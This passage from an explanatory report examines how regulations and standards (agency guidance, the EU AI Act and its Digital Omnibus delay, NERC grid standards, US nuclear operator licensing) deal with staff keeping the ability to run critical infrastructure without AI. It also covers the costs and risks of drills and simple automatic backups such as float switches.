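The agencies want staff to learn how to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a temperature sensor or their own senses. Staff should also know what to do when the AI is wrong.

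The agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation, and that operators decide in advance how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Buyers are advised to negotiate contracts that let the operator control when AI features are on or off, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to its maker. A utility with that control and a product that doesn't need a constant connection would find it easier to leave a supplier.

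All of this is voluntary. The agencies don't suggest how many people should be able to run a plant without AI, or how often they should practise. In their worked example, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise equipment effectiveness by 10%. None of these targets measures whether staff could still spot a failing generator themselves, and the company could meet the maintenance cost target by employing fewer staff.

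### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include AI meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed.

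This covers less than one might expect. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on draft guidelines.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights to suit the traffic | AI that analyses traffic flow without changing the lights |
| AI that senses pressure in a drinking-water system | AI that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
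| AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns | AI that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Robots that patrol a heating plant on fixed routes |

The Commission does not classify patrol robots as high-risk because they can only detect problems, not intervene. By that reasoning, most of the inspection robots in China's substations would not be high-risk if a European utility bought them. A robot that opened breakers in an emergency probably would be high-risk.

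The outage warning is exempt because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides how to respond. FirstEnergy's alarm program also left every decision to the operators, though the Commission could argue that the program, unlike the warning tool, was essential to safe operation. The warning tool could become essential after it is classified. If its warnings prove reliable for years and staff stop making their own checks, it may be the only precaution left. The classification depends largely on the maker's intended use for the product, and the maker can't know how a utility's staff will change.

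Some of the examples are also hard to tell apart. Grid anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but exempt when an operator checks the anomalies. The same product could fit both descriptions. The final guidelines may settle this.

### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

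| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components of infrastructure, such as AI that controls traffic lights | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The December 2027 date also applies to AI used to decide who may receive public benefits, so a European system like MiDAS would be high-risk if it counted as AI.

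The Omnibus took machinery, including robots, out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The EU's separate machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The Commission then has to add equivalent AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change on the grounds that AI increasingly does safety jobs that mechanical guards or human judgement used to do. That is a serious concern for people who work beside robots, but neither law requires a utility to show that it could inspect its substations without robots.

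A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a private water company could be buying a 2027 model in 2035, and the maker would have a reason not to improve it.

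### The power to stop a system

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

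These duties would have helped in Michigan, where managers used software to accuse people of fraud without human review. They would help less in a control room, because neither article requires an organisation to practise working without the system or to keep a minimum number of people who can do the system's work. A safe stop may not be enough either, since NATS's flight-plan software stopped safely in 2023 and still caused widespread disruption.

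The Act is more specific about staffing when AI identifies people remotely by face or another physical feature. At least two competent people usually have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no similar minimum for the number of people needed to run a grid without its AI.

A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". He points out that people don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they can't always see how it reached them. An overseer who has never done the job without AI would presumably find those decisions even harder to judge.

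The EU's directive on critical entities comes closer to requiring a fallback. Each government names the organisations that provide essential services, and these must assess their risks at least every four years. They must take measures to withstand incidents, recover from them and keep the business going, and must make staff aware of these measures, with due consideration for training and exercises. A power company could comply by running a realistic drill with its AI switched off, but a plan and a training course would probably also be enough.

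### What grid operators have to demonstrate

North America's grid standards were voluntary in 2003. They became mandatory in the United States in 2007, and NERC now enforces them under the federal energy regulator's supervision.

The control-centre standard, EOP-008, requires a plan for running the grid if the main centre stops working. A backup must be fully operating within two hours. Every year, the operator must test the plan, measure how long the changeover takes and run the backup for at least two hours without a break. An auditor can then check the result against the time limit. Two hours is twice as long as FirstEnergy had between losing its first important line and losing control, so the plan must also cover how to manage the risk until the backup is running.

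But the test mainly shows that staff can work without their usual building, because the backup centre normally has its own screens, alarms and energy management system. The standard requires that neither centre depend on the other, but if both run the same software, one fault could stop both, as it did at NATS.

Other standards cover the operators. Under PER-005, a company has to verify at least once that each operator can do each task that matters for reliability, and check again when a task changes. So it may never have to repeat the check on a task that hasn't changed, even if the operator hasn't performed it for ten years. Companies responsible for the most critical limits on the grid must also train operators for emergencies with simulation technology. Operators renew their certification every three years through continuing education.

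The restoration standards require companies to prepare to restart a grid after a blackout. Control-room operators train for this every year, and each regional coordinator holds two drills, exercises or simulations a year. Field workers whose tasks in the restoration plan go beyond their normal work get at least two hours of training every two years, which isn't much for people who might have to restore power by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015.

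The standards don't require companies to practise restoration without SCADA. In 2017, NERC, the federal energy regulator and regional bodies published *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*, a study of whether utilities could do this. Participating utilities expected to succeed, but more slowly and with more field staff. The study recommended that they add this scenario to their training.

Another standard directly addresses what went wrong in Ohio by requiring grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm program fails. This shortens *D*, the time needed to notice a failure, at very little cost and without requiring extra human skill.

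### The nuclear operator's yearly test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator individually. To keep the licence, an operator must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months. Much of the operating test is done on a simulator that reproduces the plant's own control room. The standard list of exercises includes loss of electrical power, loss of coolant and a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the reactor's power.

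The rules also require operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty. Casner's study of pilots and the Polish study of endoscopists suggest that both checks are useful, because people who work regularly can still perform worse without their usual aids.

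| Rule | What people have to show | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' guidance | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Never |
| EU AI Act | No ability to run the service without AI | Never |
| EU directive on critical entities | No set demonstration | Risk assessment at least every four years |
| NERC standard on control centres | That they can move to a backup within two hours and run it for two more | Every year |
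| NERC restoration standards | No set result, but they must train for restarting the grid | Every year for control-room operators |
| US nuclear rules | That they can handle normal and emergency operation | Test every year, written exam at least every 24 months |

Nuclear operators mainly have to prove that they can keep the reactor safe, and often the right response is to shut it down and let other power stations supply the electricity. A grid control room has no equivalent backup, so its operators would need to keep at least part of the service running. Nuclear testing would also be hard to copy for field work. A plant has a small group of operators and one control room to simulate, whereas a utility may have thousands of field workers and hundreds of substations, many of which differ from one another.

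### The cost and danger of drills

Drills for control-room staff have a modest cost. If a utility has 40 operators and each spends five days a year on drills, it loses 200 working days, roughly one employee's work for a year. Field drills cost more because crews have to travel and somebody has to cover their usual work.

Drills can also go wrong. In April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators took over. They had disabled several safety systems, and the reactor exploded, in large part because of its dangerous design. A utility that switches off remote control for practice could black out a hospital, though no drill in a substation could do as much harm as the Chernobyl test.

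Suppose a live drill costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $5 million, so its expected cost is $250,000. If a real failure happens once in 20 years and practice makes it $10 million cheaper, a yearly drill saves an average of $500,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the failure happens once in 50 years, the saving falls to $200,000 and a yearly drill loses money. A drill every two years might still be worth the cost, depending on how much people forget between drills.

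This is a good reason to use simulators and to run live drills in one district at a time, in mild weather, but a weak reason to skip drills altogether. A utility that considers it too dangerous to switch off its automation on a calm day in May has reason to doubt that it could cope without that automation in a January storm.

A stronger objection is that people can't do some jobs at all. No operator can do the job of a protective relay, and NATS's staff could enter only a small fraction of the usual flight plans by hand. A law that required full manual operation of everything would ban useful machines or, more likely, produce plans for manual operation that nobody believed would work. Regulators could instead set a minimum level of service for each function, and could also accept another machine as the fallback.

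### Simpler automatic backups

A complicated system can run the service while a simple one, which engineers can test thoroughly, is ready to take over. The nine agencies allow for this when they recommend going back to "traditional automation or manual" operation.

Suppose AI controls the pumps that fill a town's water tank and runs them when electricity is cheap. A float switch, a mechanical device that responds to the water level, starts a backup pump whenever the tank falls to 30% full, whatever the AI is doing. The town pays more for electricity when the backup runs, but it keeps its water supply.

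The backup has to start before the tank is empty. If the tank drains by 20 percentage points an hour and the backup pump needs half an hour to start, the level will fall from 30% to 20% before the pump is running. If engineers had set the switch at 8% to give the AI more freedom, the tank would be empty after 24 minutes, six minutes before the pump started. The condition *D* + *A* < *T* still applies, but a machine can make *D* and *A* short and predictable.

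*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes how the Boeing 777's flight controls pair advanced software with a simpler backup based on the older Boeing 747. Power grids have relays that automatically disconnect some customers when frequency drops too far, which can prevent a complete blackout.

Unlike human operators, simple backups don't get bored or lose their skills, but they can fail together with the main system if the two share a part. If the AI and the backup pump both relied on one faulty level sensor, neither would react as the tank emptied. American rules for one common type of reactor address this by requiring certain emergency equipment to have a different design from the normal shutdown system, from the sensor's output through to the device that acts.

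A simple backup also does only what its designers planned for. The float switch can keep the tank full, but it can't repair a burst pipe or notice that the water is contaminated. Grid relays can disconnect a district in a fraction of a second, but people have to decide when to reconnect it. And the backup needs spare parts and engineers who understand it, which the FAA is already struggling to find for its older systems.

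Automatic backups are therefore most useful for giving people more time. If the float switch can keep the town supplied for two days, the water company needs a crew that can arrive and fix the controls in that time, rather than one that can run the pumps by hand within the hour. A regulator could test both kinds of fallback by having the company switch off the AI in part of its network once a year and record how much of the service continued, for how long, and how many people it took.
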